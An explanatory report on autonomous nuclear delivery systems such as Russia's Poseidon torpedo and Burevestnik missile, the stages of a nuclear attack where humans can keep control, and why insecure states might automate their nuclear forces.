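# Autonomous nuclear delivery systems and human control in nuclear command

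## What autonomous nuclear delivery means and where a human can exercise control

An autonomous nuclear delivery system is an uncrewed platform or vehicle that carries a nuclear weapon and performs long or complex parts of its mission without human input. Nuclear delivery systems have long had limited autonomy. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) guides itself throughout its flight, which takes roughly thirty minutes from Russia to the continental United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Some newer weapons can take days to reach their targets. Russia's Poseidon, an uncrewed nuclear-powered torpedo, would take about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait at its reported top speed, and about 57 hours from the Barents Sea, according to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019). A person orders the launch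 in both cases, but the torpedo could still be under way after the war has ended or the order has turned out to rest on a false alarm.

Autonomous nuclear delivery systems are at an early stage. Vladimir Putin says that Russia successfully tested Poseidon and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, Burevestnik, in late October 2025 (Starchak, 2026). That same month, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that no autonomous nuclear system was thought to be in operation yet.

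Who decides to launch a nuclear weapon and who controls it after launch are separate questions, though they are easy to confuse. A government could let a computer decide to launch and still deliver the warheads with missiles of a decades-old design. It could also leave the decision to its president and build a torpedo that nobody can contact after launch.

### Retaliation and the threats to it

Nuclear deterrence rests mostly on the threat of retaliation. A state tries to persuade its enemies that if they launched a nuclear attack, the retaliation would do them more damage than any gain could justify. This requires a second-strike capability, which means that enough of the state's weapons and the system that commands them would survive an attack to hit back. When two rivals both have this capability, neither gains by going first, a condition strategists call mutually assured destruction.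 Horowitz and colleagues point out that even a low probability of a single weapon getting through could be enough to deter, since one weapon can destroy a city.

Counterforce is an attack on the weapons themselves and the command system behind them. Mobile targets such as submarines and truck-mounted missiles are hard to hit because the attacker has to find them and then track them until its warheads arrive. Decapitation is an attack that kills leaders or cuts them off before they can order retaliation, since even a fully working arsenal is useless if nobody with authority can reach it.

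One answer to counterforce is launch on warning. The state fires when its sensors report an incoming attack, before any warhead has exploded, so that the enemy's warheads land on empty silos. The National Security Archive (2019) published a 1968 history in which Strategic Air Command, then in charge of American bombers and ICBMs, described a "fire on warning doctrine" as the best military answer to Soviet submarine missiles aimed at its silos. The option entered US war plans under presidents Carter and Reagan. American officials tend to call it "launch under attack", a label Su and colleagues find misleading because the American missiles would leave before the attacking warheads went off.

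The obvious danger of prompt launch is a false alarm. The United States has received several, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) records that some analysts outside government would give up the prompt-launch option for that reason. A president could instead wait and strike back with whatever forces remained. That would give time to find out what had happened, but if the alarm was real, nuclear weapons would explode on American soil first.

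In pre-delegation, leaders authorise subordinates in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, for example if the subordinates lose contact with the capital. This allows retaliation even after a decapitation strike, which kills the leaders. But it also gives more people the power to start a nuclear war, and they may have to use it when they know very little about what is going on. Horowitz and colleagues group further automation of the launch process with pre-delegation, as steps a state might take if it feared losing its forces before it could respond.

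### Platforms, vehicles and two kinds of automation

A launch platform is the submarine, aircraft, truck or silo that carries nuclear weapons and releases them. The delivery vehicle is the missile, bomb or torpedo that takes the warhead from the platform to its target, and it does not come back. Poseidon is a delivery vehicle by this definition, even though it travels like a small submarine. Delivery vehicles have always travelled without people aboard, while platforms have historically had crews, either on board or in a control centre.

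An armed platform can go on patrol before anyone has decided to attack. If it is crewed, the people on board have physical control of its weapons, whereas delivery vehicles have never carried a crew. Horowitz and colleagues argue that a government that sends out an uncrewed platform has in effect delegated the decision to start a nuclear war to a mixture of radio links and onboard software, because nobody is there to control the weapons physically.

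Burevestnik blurs the line between missile and platform. Russia reportedly flew one of these missiles for 15 hours over 14,000 kilometres in October 2025. Dmitry Kornev, who edits the outlet MilitaryRussia, claims that it can stay airborne for months while it waits for orders, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Showcases Nuclear Capabilities*. That is far longer than the reported flight, but if Kornev is right, the missile could do part of a platform's job, and launching it would not yet commit anyone to an attack.

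Automation also takes two technical forms. In a rule-based system, engineers write if-then instructions for each situation. Airline autopilots work this way, and so has most automation in nuclear forces. Such systems are reliable in circumstances their designers foresaw but often do badly in others. In machine learning, the system derives its behaviour from data instead of from rules written by engineers. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, 2019) describes machine-learning systems as brittle, meaning that they can fail badly on tasks slightly unlike those in their training. They are also opaque, so people struggle to explain why they produced a given output. An adversary may be able to fool them by feeding their sensors false signals.

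Horowitz and colleagues judged in 2019 that machine learning was too immature to run nuclear operations without human control. The technology has since improved greatly. The reason that has held up best is that nobody has data on the run-up to a real surprise nuclear attack, so a warning system has no true examples to learn from. Su and colleagues still list the shortage of data on nuclear crises as a common concern.

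A weapon can be autonomous without machine learning. A torpedo that follows a preset route for two days without human contact can run on preprogrammed rules. An arsenal of ordinary missiles could also depend heavily on machine learning if a trained model sorted the warning data.

### In, on and out of the loop

The human role is usually described in one of three ways. A human is "in the loop" if the system cannot take a step until a person acts, "on the loop" if the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, and "out of the loop" if the system acts and nobody can intervene. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* traces "in the loop" to a 2012 US Department of Defense definition, under which a person must select the specific targets and authorise the attack on them.

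By that definition, an ICBM has a human in the loop because people chose its target and ordered the launch. The definition does not cover the half hour of flight. Su and colleagues relay the objection that "human in the loop" suggests a person interacts with the weapon continuously from launch to impact, which is nearly impossible in practice.

Labels such as "on the loop" and "out of the loop" make more sense for single steps than for whole weapons. A supervisor is "on the loop" only with a working connection and enough time to intervene. A supervisor who has a stop button but no radio contact is out of the loop, even if official procedures assign them a supervisory role.

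### The stages of a nuclear attack

To see where a person can act, it helps to divide a nuclear attack into seven stages:

1. Warning: sensors report a possible attack, and someone or something judges whether it is real.
2. Decision: whoever holds the authority chooses whether to use nuclear weapons.
3. Authentication: the people who receive the order check that it is genuine.
4. Release: the weapon leaves its platform.
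5. Transit: the weapon travels.
6. Choice of target: someone or something settles what the weapon will hit.
7. Detonation: the warhead explodes.

The order of these stages can vary. A state that strikes first may skip the warning stage, and for most missiles people choose the target well before release. The early stages are handled by nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which consists of the people, sensors, procedures and links a state uses to warn, order and restrain its nuclear forces.

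At the warning stage, a person can judge that a reported attack is not real. An early-warning team in Colorado has three minutes to decide whether an apparent missile is real, according to a radio report carried by Ideastream Public Media (2017). Satellites detect a launch first, and ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight, ten to fifteen minutes into the attack on a timeline by the disarmament group Global Zero (2020). Neighbouring states have much less time. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead, according to an adviser to its prime minister cited by Su and colleagues. Human judgement in half a minute is not worth much, which is a reason both to automate this stage and to avoid acting on its results.

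The decision stage is where a person can refuse, wait, or choose a smaller attack. In the United States that person is the president alone. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, traces this "sole authority" to a policy that the National Security Council adopted in 1948. India gives the power to a political council. The Congressional Research Service estimates that an American president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose. Global Zero estimates seven minutes at most, and Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, put it at about one minute in the radio report. All three estimates apply to a president who wants the option of firing before the enemy's warheads land. A president willing to wait until after the attack has no such deadline but may not survive it.

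The American system authenticates a launch order with two checks. The Pentagon's war room first asks the president to prove his or her identity with a set of codes, then transmits an order about half the length of a tweet. Missile crews take sealed codes out of a safe, compare them with the codes in the message, and can stop the order if they don't match. The codes only establish where the order came from, so a mistaken order from the real president would pass both checks.

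Release is the last step that American missile crews physically control. Business Insider's *Here's how easy it is for the US president to launch a nuclear weapon* reports that five crews in separate places control a group of 50 land-based missiles, and each crew "votes" for launch by turning its keys. Two votes are enough, so the missiles would launch even if three crews refused. A submarine takes about fifteen minutes to launch after receiving the order, which four people aboard, including the captain, authenticate. On an uncrewed platform, a remote operator or software carries out the release.

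A person can intervene during transit only if the weapon's designers provided a way to do so. A ballistic missile navigates by measuring its own motion, in some cases with a check against the stars, and needs no further instructions. These missiles also launch quickly. A 1975 RAND study, as described by the National Security Archive, estimated that Minuteman ICBMs would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision. A slower weapon with a radio link could in principle turn back, change course or disarm itself on command. Horowitz and colleagues warn that the same link may let a hacker in, and that cutting it makes the weapon somewhat more secure but impossible to recall.

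People normally choose targets when they write the war plan, but automation already plays a part in targeting. After the Cold War, the United States and Russia stopped aiming their missiles at each other in peacetime. American missiles reportedly pointed at open ocean instead, and either country could restore its wartime targets in about ten seconds. Horowitz and colleagues also cite reports that a Russian missile launched without a flight plan would revert automatically to its wartime target in the United States. An accidental launch would then hit the same target as a deliberate one. A weapon that chose its own target would take automation further and could strike the wrong country. As of 2019, the same researchers had found no evidence that Poseidon could choose its own target.

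Detonation has been automatic from the start. At Hiroshima, a radar fuze set off the bomb at a height its designers had chosen. But the decisive human act could also come at this last stage. For example, a torpedo could lie on the seabed off a port and explode only when someone sent it a signal.

### Control at one stage without control at another

Because the stages are separable, a state can keep a person at the launch decision and nobody at the later stages, or the reverse. The table shows some combinations, the last of which is hypothetical. Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, was a Soviet system for retaliating after the leadership had died.

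| Arrangement | Who decides to launch | Who controls the weapon afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM in a silo | The head of state, with crews to carry out the order | Nobody, for about half an hour |
| Poseidon, if it has no working link | The head of state | Nobody, for up to two days or more |
| Perimeter, as former Soviet officers described it | Duty officers in a bunker, after sensors and a timer hand them the authority | Nobody, since the weapons are ordinary missiles |
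| Uncrewed bomber that takes off automatically on warning | A computer | A remote operator, who must authorise any strike |

The first two rows are formally the same arrangement, but they differ in how much can change in the world while the weapon is out of reach. That depends on the weapon's speed as much as on its software.

Perimeter automated the transfer of authority but left the act of launching to people. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) worry mainly about a state that also automates the launch by letting sensors trigger it directly, which would not require a new kind of missile.

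The bomber in the last row may be less dangerous than it looks. Horowitz and colleagues observe that if a weapon can loiter until it receives separate permission to strike, its launch need not mean that an attack is imminent. Humans could then reverse the computer's mistake as long as the aircraft had fuel and the communications link held. But an enemy who saw the take-off on radar might respond before knowing whether an attack was coming.

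These details affect what governments' promises of human control cover. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024 that humans should control "the decision to use nuclear weapons". A torpedo launched on a president's order satisfies that wording even if nobody can reach it for the next two days. The broader American wording covers actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision, which might or might not include the torpedo's voyage. Su and colleagues found that states had yet to define which specific actions must stay under human oversight. In its latest review, in July 2026, the Arms Control Association reported no agreed definitions and no active talks between the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice.

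## Why weaker nuclear states might want autonomous delivery

According to the main theory, the states that build autonomous nuclear weapons will be insecure ones. Horowitz and colleagues argued in 2019 that the less a government trusts its second-strike capability, the more risk of accident it will accept to make its forces harder to destroy. They expected such a government to take some or all of these steps: automate its early warning to react faster, send out uncrewed platforms that can stay on patrol longer, let weapons choose more of their own targets, and automate more of the launch process.

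The theory also predicts that states confident in their second strike will hold back. Such a state could miss the first signs of an attack and still retaliate, so faster machines would gain it little, while an accident would harm it as much as any other state. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, extended the argument to artificial intelligence (AI) in nuclear forces generally. He expects the United States to stay cautious because it trusts its second strike, and notes that it decided against an uncrewed nuclear version of its new B-21 bomber. He also concedes that militaries have put too little AI into their nuclear forces for anyone to test the theory properly. For now, it rests on reasoning about incentives and a handful of cases.

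### A simple model of retaliation

A state can doubt its second strike for several reasons, and they call for different remedies. A short formula separates them:

expected retaliation = warheads × share surviving × probability the order arrives × share penetrating defences

The first term is the number of warheads the state owns before the attack. The others are the share of them that survives, the chance that a valid launch order reaches the surviving forces, and the share of launched warheads that gets past the enemy's defences. As an illustration, which describes no real country, take a state with 100 warheads. A fifth of them survive, the order has a 70% chance of arriving, and half of the launched warheads get through:

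100 × 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 7

Seven nuclear explosions would be a catastrophe for any attacker, but seven is only an average. About ten warheads land if the order arrives, and none land if it doesn't, because a missing order stops every weapon at once. The attacker therefore has a 30% chance of suffering no retaliation. Doubling the arsenal to 200 warheads would raise the average to 14 without changing that chance.

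If the order is certain to arrive, the average number of successful warheads rises only from 7 to 10, but the chance of no retaliation almost disappears. With 100 warheads that each have an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 1 in 38,000. A state that fears being unable to retaliate at all should therefore look first at its command system, while a state that cares about the average should buy more warheads or hide them better.

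Warheads on the same submarine are lost together, so their failures aren't independent. Suppose the same 100 warheads are on five submarines, each with a 20% chance of surviving. On average 20 warheads still survive, but there is a 33% chance that the enemy sinks all five boats. Including the unreliable order, the chance of no retaliation is about 53%, even though the average retaliation is still seven warheads. A state with only a few platforms therefore has good reason to want more, and uncrewed ones may be a cheap way to get them.

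### What each fear does to the numbers

| What the state fears | Term it lowers | Autonomous remedy | Ordinary remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise non-nuclear strikes on silos and bases | Share surviving | Uncrewed bombers or submarines that stay out for long periods | Mobile launchers, hardened silos |
| AI-aided tracking of mobile launchers and submarines | Share surviving | Many small uncrewed platforms | Decoys, jamming, quieter submarines |
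| Decapitation | Probability the order arrives | Automated launch procedures | Back-up command posts and radio links, pre-delegation |
| Missile defence | Share penetrating | A torpedo or low-flying missile that avoids the interceptors | Decoys, more warheads |

An autonomous delivery vehicle does not help a state whose main fear is decapitation. Poseidon may get past every American interceptor, but somebody still has to order its launch. A government worried that no one would survive to give that order would be more interested in automating the launch itself, as the Soviet Union partly did with Perimeter.

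It could also build sturdier communications, which carry much less risk. Horowitz and colleagues suggest long-endurance uncrewed aircraft that could relay messages if an enemy destroyed the satellites. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) points to large constellations of small satellites in low orbit, which could replace the few big ones that now carry strategic communications. An enemy would have to destroy a great many of the small satellites to cut the link. SpaceX's Starlink satellites cost about $250,000 each, compared with about $50 million each for those in Iridium, a network from around 2000. The relay aircraft and the satellites would also be highly automated, but neither would carry a nuclear weapon.

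Weakness in conventional forces is a broader motive. A state that expects to lose a conventional war may plan to use or threaten nuclear weapons early, so it depends on them more. Its enemy's stronger conventional forces also include precision missiles that could destroy those weapons before either side has used a nuclear weapon. Horowitz adds that AI may speed up conventional war so much that leaders fear losing before they have time to think about nuclear use. That would push them towards launch on warning or pre-delegation.

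Military robots could make this imbalance worse. According to Horowitz and colleagues, the Russian strategists V.N. Gorbunov and S.A. Bogdanov wrote in 2009 that robotic systems might one day achieve battlefield results comparable to those of nuclear weapons. But robots could also narrow the gap, because much of the technology comes from commercial companies and spreads quickly. A weaker army might then catch up with a stronger one and rely less on its nuclear weapons.

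### Can AI find mobile missiles and submarines?

If AI made mobile missiles and submarines easy to find, even states that now feel secure might start to doubt their second strike.

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argued in 2017 that better sensors and more accurate weapons were already making nuclear arsenals easier to destroy. They pictured satellites passing over roads every 24 minutes, with drones and other aircraft covering the gaps. Algorithms would combine the data fast enough to follow each missile truck.

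Commercial satellites now photograph the same place more often and in finer detail. Fetter and Sankaran recount that the two French SPOT satellites, launched from 1986 on, could photograph a given place once a day at a resolution of 10 metres. The company Planet now has 21 SkySat satellites that make six passes a day at half a metre, and it plans to reach 30 passes a day, or one every 48 minutes on average. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour would cover 32 kilometres between those passes, so the gaps would still matter. But governments also have their own satellites, and China launched more than 400 in about two years as part of an effort to improve military surveillance and targeting.

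Horowitz and colleagues doubt that any of this is enough for a disarming strike. The attacker would have to track every launcher at once, pass the positions to its weapons and hit the trucks before they moved, without missing a single missile, while the defender hid, jammed sensors and put out decoys. They also object that Lieber and Press assume the attacker's sensors are all working, which fits a surprise attack in peacetime better than a nuclear war that grows out of a conventional one. By then each side would probably have spent days trying to disable the other's sensors.

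Submarines are even harder to track and destroy. Small, cheap underwater drones have little power, which limits the range of their sensors, so a navy would need a great many of them to watch even a small area. Their batteries also run down. Gliders that draw energy from temperature differences in the sea can stay out for very long periods, but they are too slow to follow a submarine. Underwater messages travel only short distances and carry little data, and an enemy can jam the relays on the surface. If the drones do find a submarine, a ship or aircraft with a suitable weapon has to arrive before they lose contact. The process can take hours or days for a single submarine, and a disarming strike would have to succeed against the whole fleet almost simultaneously.

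Navies could watch narrow passages with fewer sensors. But Horowitz and colleagues count only Britain and China as states whose submarines must go through such passages to threaten their main targets, and China's land-based missiles can reach the same targets.

Most of these objections date from 2019, and AI has since advanced much faster than experts expected. Horowitz cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher thought machines would need about 45 years to do mathematical research, but machines were doing it by 2026. The objections about sorting data and coordinating large groups of drones are therefore weaker now. The objections about batteries, underwater communication and the time a weapon takes to arrive have held up better, because improved software does little to solve those problems. Horowitz still thinks a disarming strike would be very difficult, but accepts that the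 risk would grow if all these technologies improved faster than expected.

AI and better sensors can also help the side hiding its forces. Fetter and Sankaran expect them to offer new ways to deceive an attacker, along with better warning and navigation. Overall, these technologies could make the forces either more or less likely to survive, and the effect may differ between a large country with forests and a small one with few roads.

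Horowitz and colleagues warn that leaders who believe AI is about to expose their weapons might raise alert levels or delegate launch authority, even if they are wrong.

### Endurance, cost and disloyal crews

Uncrewed platforms would be attractive even without a new threat, partly because of their endurance. The longest missions by American B-2 bomber crews lasted about 40 hours, whereas uncrewed aircraft had flown for 80 hours by 2015. Horowitz thinks uncrewed bombers might stay up for weeks or months with refuelling in the air, and uncrewed submarines might stay at sea for years. The record that Horowitz and colleagues give for a refuelled flight is 64 days, set in 1958 by a Cessna light aircraft with people aboard, but no country would run a nuclear bomber force that way.

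Endurance raises the share of bombers that survive an attack, since a missile aimed at an airbase cannot destroy a bomber that is elsewhere. It could also let a state keep more of its force on patrol without training more crews. Horowitz argues that this might make a crisis safer, because a state with few weapons would have less reason to fear losing them all on the ground.

Uncrewed aircraft may also be cheaper than crewed bombers, which matters to a poor state. But Horowitz and colleagues point out that a cheap aircraft is usually easier to shoot down. In the model, the state gains platforms, but a smaller share of them penetrates defences. Whether this is a net benefit depends on the enemy's air defences.

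The last motive is distrust of the armed forces, which is common among autocrats. Horowitz suggests that they may fear a crew would refuse an order to use nuclear weapons. With automation, fewer people would have to carry out the order, and a small group of loyalists could run the whole force from a command post that the regime controls. The American ICBM force guards against refusals with spare crews, but these would do little to reassure a ruler who suspects the whole officer corps.

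Some of this fear falls outside the model. A ruler may worry more that the crew will turn its weapons on the regime than that it will fail to retaliate, and removing the crew helps even if no foreign enemy is planning an attack.

Autocrats have reasons to hesitate too. A ruler who wants personal control may not want to hand any of it to software. Many autocrats also protect themselves from coups by keeping rival armed forces, so that no single commander becomes too powerful. A centralised robotic force would undo that arrangement. Horowitz notes that Leninist states such as China tend not to set their forces against each other, so they might find centralisation easier to accept.

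### Russia and American missile defence

Russia is the main case for the insecurity theory because its government has given insecurity as its reason for building the weapons. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles, so that both would stay exposed to retaliation. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, and its new missile defence system became operational in 2004.

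In a speech to parliament on 1 March 2018, Vladimir Putin confirmed that Russia was developing the torpedo now called Poseidon and presented it as a response to American missile defence. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Russian leaders feared that American precision weapons could destroy most of Russia's missiles on the ground, and that American interceptors could then shoot down the few that Russia managed to launch.

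The number of interceptors makes this hard to accept as a description of 2018. The Washington think tank CSIS's profile *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System* records that the Bush administration planned 44 interceptors and that the Obama administration cut the plan to 30, then restored it to 44 in 2013. The Pentagon installed the 44th in November 2017, four months before Putin's speech. The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength*, published in March 2026, still gives an estimate of 44.

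Russia has many times more warheads than that. The New START treaty allowed it 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. If an American first strike destroyed 80% of them, the launch order reached the rest, and each of the 44 American interceptors hit a different warhead, Russia would still land 266. The interceptors could stop the whole retaliation only if the first strike destroyed about 97% of the Russian force. Once the interceptors run out, every further missile warhead gets through, so a torpedo that no interceptor can reach adds no more than another ordinary missile would.

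In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities* (2026), a transcript from April, Assistant Secretary of Defense Marc Berkowitz similarly called the existing system a very limited, single-layer defence designed against a small North Korean attack. He added that the country had no defence against hypersonic weapons or advanced cruise missiles. Berkowitz was asking Congress for money, so he had reason to stress the gaps. But if he was right, Russia could get past American defences with a more conventional cruise missile and did not need a nuclear-powered one.

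Russia's case looks stronger if its planners were thinking about the 2030s. New nuclear weapons take many years to develop, and no treaty has limited American missile defences since 2002. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a far larger system, now called Golden Dome, to defend against missile attacks from any country, including "peer" rivals.

By late 2026 the programme's aims had become more modest. General Michael Guetlein, who runs it, said in September that its priority was defence against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first stage, due in 2028, mostly connects existing systems, and the second, due in 2035, relies on newer technology. Twelve contractors have passed ground tests for space-based interceptors, and flight tests should begin in 2027. But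 DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that Senate appropriators criticised the programme's funding plan in November, and that Guetlein had warned in August that failing to agree on funding could put the whole project at risk.

Even the full version would have limits. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimated that a system broadly matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The Budget Office had to price a notional system because the Pentagon had not shared its plans. Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years and says outside estimates misunderstand the design. The notional system would have 7,800 interceptors in orbit, which could engage only ten targets at a time, according to TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion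 Golden Dome Cost Estimate*. DefenseScoop quotes the Budget Office's warning that a full-scale attack by a peer could overwhelm the system.

A Russian planner could reply that Russia would be firing only the missiles that had survived an American first strike, perhaps a few at a time, and that a defence that fails against a thousand warheads might stop thirty. Interceptors in orbit could also, in principle, hit missiles soon after launch, before they release dummy warheads as decoys. A torpedo would avoid these defences entirely because it travels underwater.

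This reply is a reasonable argument for insurance, but Putin announced the weapon seven years before Trump ordered Golden Dome, so Golden Dome is at most a reason for Russia to keep funding it. Each country's program also gives the other a new reason for concern. Washington justifies Golden Dome partly by fears about its own second strike, which Berkowitz told the senators the system would protect.

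### Other explanations for Russia's choice

If Russia only wanted more warheads to get through, it had cheaper options. It could add decoys or more warheads to its existing missiles, or move more of those missiles onto trucks. These options use technology Russia already has and don't require a reactor small enough to fit inside a torpedo.

Poseidon is also seriously limited as a weapon of retaliation because it can only reach the coast. Horowitz and colleagues point out that it cannot hit inland missile silos, command centres or cities. They conclude that it adds only marginally to Russia's deterrent, even if it can evade every American submarine hunter. It might be more useful against aircraft carriers, but that reason for building it would have more to do with fighting a war at sea than with surviving a first strike.

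Other motives may explain as much as insecurity does. A weapon that no other country has brings prestige, especially to a government that wants others to treat it as America's equal. Russia could also want it partly as a bargaining chip to trade for limits on missile defence. The shipyards and design bureaus that work on it have an interest in keeping the contracts. These motives are plausible, but the public record does not show how much each mattered in Moscow. Putin's speech cannot settle the question, because a leader motivated mainly by prestige would also say that the weapon was a response to a threat.

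Russia's response to an arms control offer could help to separate these explanations. If missile defence is its real concern, Russia should be willing to trade Poseidon for firm limits on interceptors. If it refused a good offer of that kind, prestige or industrial interests would look more important.

### North Korea, China, Pakistan and Britain

North Korea has much more reason to feel insecure than Russia. The Pentagon built its existing missile defence with North Korea in mind, and 44 interceptors are a serious obstacle to a small arsenal. If the illustrative state with 100 warheads had 20 left after a first strike, it would face more than two interceptors per warhead. North Korea is also poor, and its leader has obvious reasons to worry about coups. In line with the theory, North Korea announced in 2023 that it had tested an underwater nuclear drone. Being limited to coastal targets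 matters less for North Korea. Horowitz and colleagues note that a nuclear torpedo is more valuable against a country whose main targets are by the sea, and that describes Japan better than the United States.

China has responded to its fears differently. Its officials worry more about missing a real attack than about reacting to a false alarm, because they doubt their sensors would detect a sudden American strike. Horowitz and colleagues reported in 2019 that China was investing heavily in AI that could help its forces recognise such an attack and respond quickly. This is automation at the warning stage, and people can still make the launch decision. For delivery, China has relied on ordinary measures such as mobile missiles and a larger arsenal. An insecure state may well therefore take risks with automation without building an autonomous weapon.

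Pakistan's main problem is India's stronger conventional army, and Pakistan has indicated that it might use nuclear weapons on a limited scale to avoid defeat. Horowitz names Pakistan and North Korea as states that might find automation tempting, but gives no example of a Pakistani programme. Indian missiles could arrive within minutes, and a slow torpedo or a long-endurance drone would not give Pakistan's leaders more time to decide. So if they do turn to automation, they are more likely to automate warning and launch than delivery.

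A state's confidence in its nuclear deterrent depends on more than the size of its arsenal. Britain has joined the United States and France in promising to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, although its arsenal is far smaller than Russia's and its submarines have to pass through known chokepoints. Its warhead count alone would place it among the states most interested in autonomous delivery, but its government appears to trust its submarines, and it also has a powerful ally.

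That makes the theory difficult to test. If analysts infer a government's insecurity from its decision to build autonomous weapons, no case could contradict the theory. They would need a separate measure, such as the government's own assessment of how many of its warheads would survive an attack, but governments keep those assessments secret. Rough estimates by outsiders don't fit the theory neatly. Russia has one of the two largest arsenals and has gone furthest with these weapons, while Pakistan, which is much more exposed, has no known programme. Technical ability probably matters as well as motive, since few countries can build a small naval reactor.

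Horowitz thinks most governments will avoid uncrewed nuclear platforms that weaken their control, because leaders want their nuclear weapons to work and dislike having their choices restricted. He makes an exception for Russia and calls it "admittedly a large caveat".

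## The weapons being built and the ones refused

Russia is developing two nuclear weapons that would travel for many hours without a crew, the torpedo Poseidon and the cruise missile Burevestnik. North Korea says it has tested a third, an underwater drone called Haeil. The United States designed its new bomber, the B-21, to allow flight without a crew, but keeps a crew aboard for nuclear missions. Most publicly available figures on the Russian and North Korean weapons come from the two governments or their state media, and neither government has released test data that outsiders could check.

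### Poseidon's size, speed and warhead

Soviet designers thought of a giant nuclear torpedo in the 1950s, as an alternative to delivering heavy warheads by missile. According to Phoenix's *Nuclear Warhead Plus Nuclear Power!* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article in the Russian newspaper Izvestia, two Russian design bureaus began preliminary work on the present weapon around 1990. That was more than a decade before the US withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which Putin gives as the reason for building it. The public first heard of the project in 2015, when a Russian television report showed a page describing a system for hitting economic targets on an enemy's coast and contaminating the area for a long time.

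Izvestia reports that Poseidon is about 20 metres long and up to 2 metres in diameter, while *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) gives a length of 24 metres. Either way, it is about three times as long as an ordinary heavy torpedo and much too wide for a normal torpedo tube, so only specially built submarines can carry it. Nilsen also reports a range of 10,000 kilometres and a maximum depth of 1,000 metres. Other accounts call the range unlimited because the torpedo has a nuclear reactor, though in practice it would probably be limited by how long the machinery keeps working.

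Its speed is more doubtful. Russian media have reported up to 200 kilometres an hour, according to an Associated Press story carried by Newsday (2025). Izvestia gives 60 to 70 knots, or 110 to 130 kilometres an hour. The difference is larger than it looks because the power a body needs to move through water rises with the cube of its speed:

power ≈ ½ × water density × drag coefficient × frontal area × speed³

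A smooth body two metres across with a drag coefficient of 0.1 needs about 6 megawatts to overcome drag underwater at 120 kilometres an hour and about 28 megawatts at 200. The higher figure is roughly the propulsion power of a nuclear attack submarine. Putin says Poseidon's reactor is 100 times smaller than a submarine's. He may have meant its volume rather than its output, but the lower speed is still much easier to believe.

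Putin also says nothing can intercept the weapon. Very few torpedoes could catch it from behind, and it would run too deep for some of those. But a large object moving at 60 knots is loud, so an enemy might well hear it coming and could try to attack it from ahead. At low speed it would be quieter and harder to find, but also easier to catch.

Putin has said only that the warhead is significantly more powerful than that of Sarmat, Russia's newest ICBM. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), part of the Nuclear Notebook series of arsenal estimates, treats its yield as a rumour, "possibly in the multi-megaton range". Figures in the press have ranged from two to 100 megatons, and one megaton is more than 60 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

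Russian media have also claimed that the explosion would send a radioactive tsunami over the coast. American research during the Cold War gave reason to doubt this, because large waves from an underwater explosion tend to break on the continental shelf and lose much of their energy before reaching land. Even without such a wave, a multi-megaton explosion inside a harbour would destroy the port and spread heavy contamination.

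### Poseidon's submarines and tests

Russia has built two submarines to carry Poseidon, Belgorod and Khabarovsk, and each can reportedly hold six of the torpedoes. Belgorod joined the navy in July 2022. Khabarovsk's hull follows the design of Russia's Borei-class missile submarines but is much shorter because it has no section for ballistic missiles.

The Sevmash shipyard began building Khabarovsk in July 2014 for delivery in 2020, according to Nilsen, but launched it only in November 2025. Russian military blogs reported that it first went to sea on 17 August 2026. Neither the shipyard nor Russian state media had confirmed the voyage when Nilsen wrote about it the next day, although a photograph on social media appeared to show the boat leaving port. Izvestia later reported that trials had begun in August.

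A sister boat, Orenburg, is supposed to reach the navy by 2027, according to Kristensen and colleagues. But Nilsen writes that work on it started only in 2025. If Orenburg took as long to build as Khabarovsk, the shipyard would launch it in 2036. Later boats of a class usually take less time to build, but 2027 still looks unrealistic. Nobody outside Russia seems to know whether work on a third boat has begun.

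The torpedo's underwater trials started in December 2018. In November 2022 the navy apparently abandoned a test, and in January 2023 it reportedly launched a mock-up from Belgorod. That same month, the Russian state agency TASS reported that industry had produced a first batch of the weapons.

That report looks premature given what Putin said on 29 October 2025. He announced a successful test held the day before and said that for the first time the navy had not only launched Poseidon from a submarine with a booster engine but also started its reactor, which drove it "for a certain period of time". So when TASS reported the first batch, the reactor had never powered a torpedo launched from a submarine. Putin did not say where the test took place, or how far or how fast the torpedo went. Reuters' *Putin says Russia tested Poseidon nuclear-capable super torpedo* (2025) noted that few details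 of the weapon are confirmed.

The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026) cites a US Defense Intelligence Agency statement that Russia tested both Poseidon and its nuclear-powered cruise missile in 2025. This makes it very likely that the tests took place, but it does not confirm that they went as well as Russia claimed.

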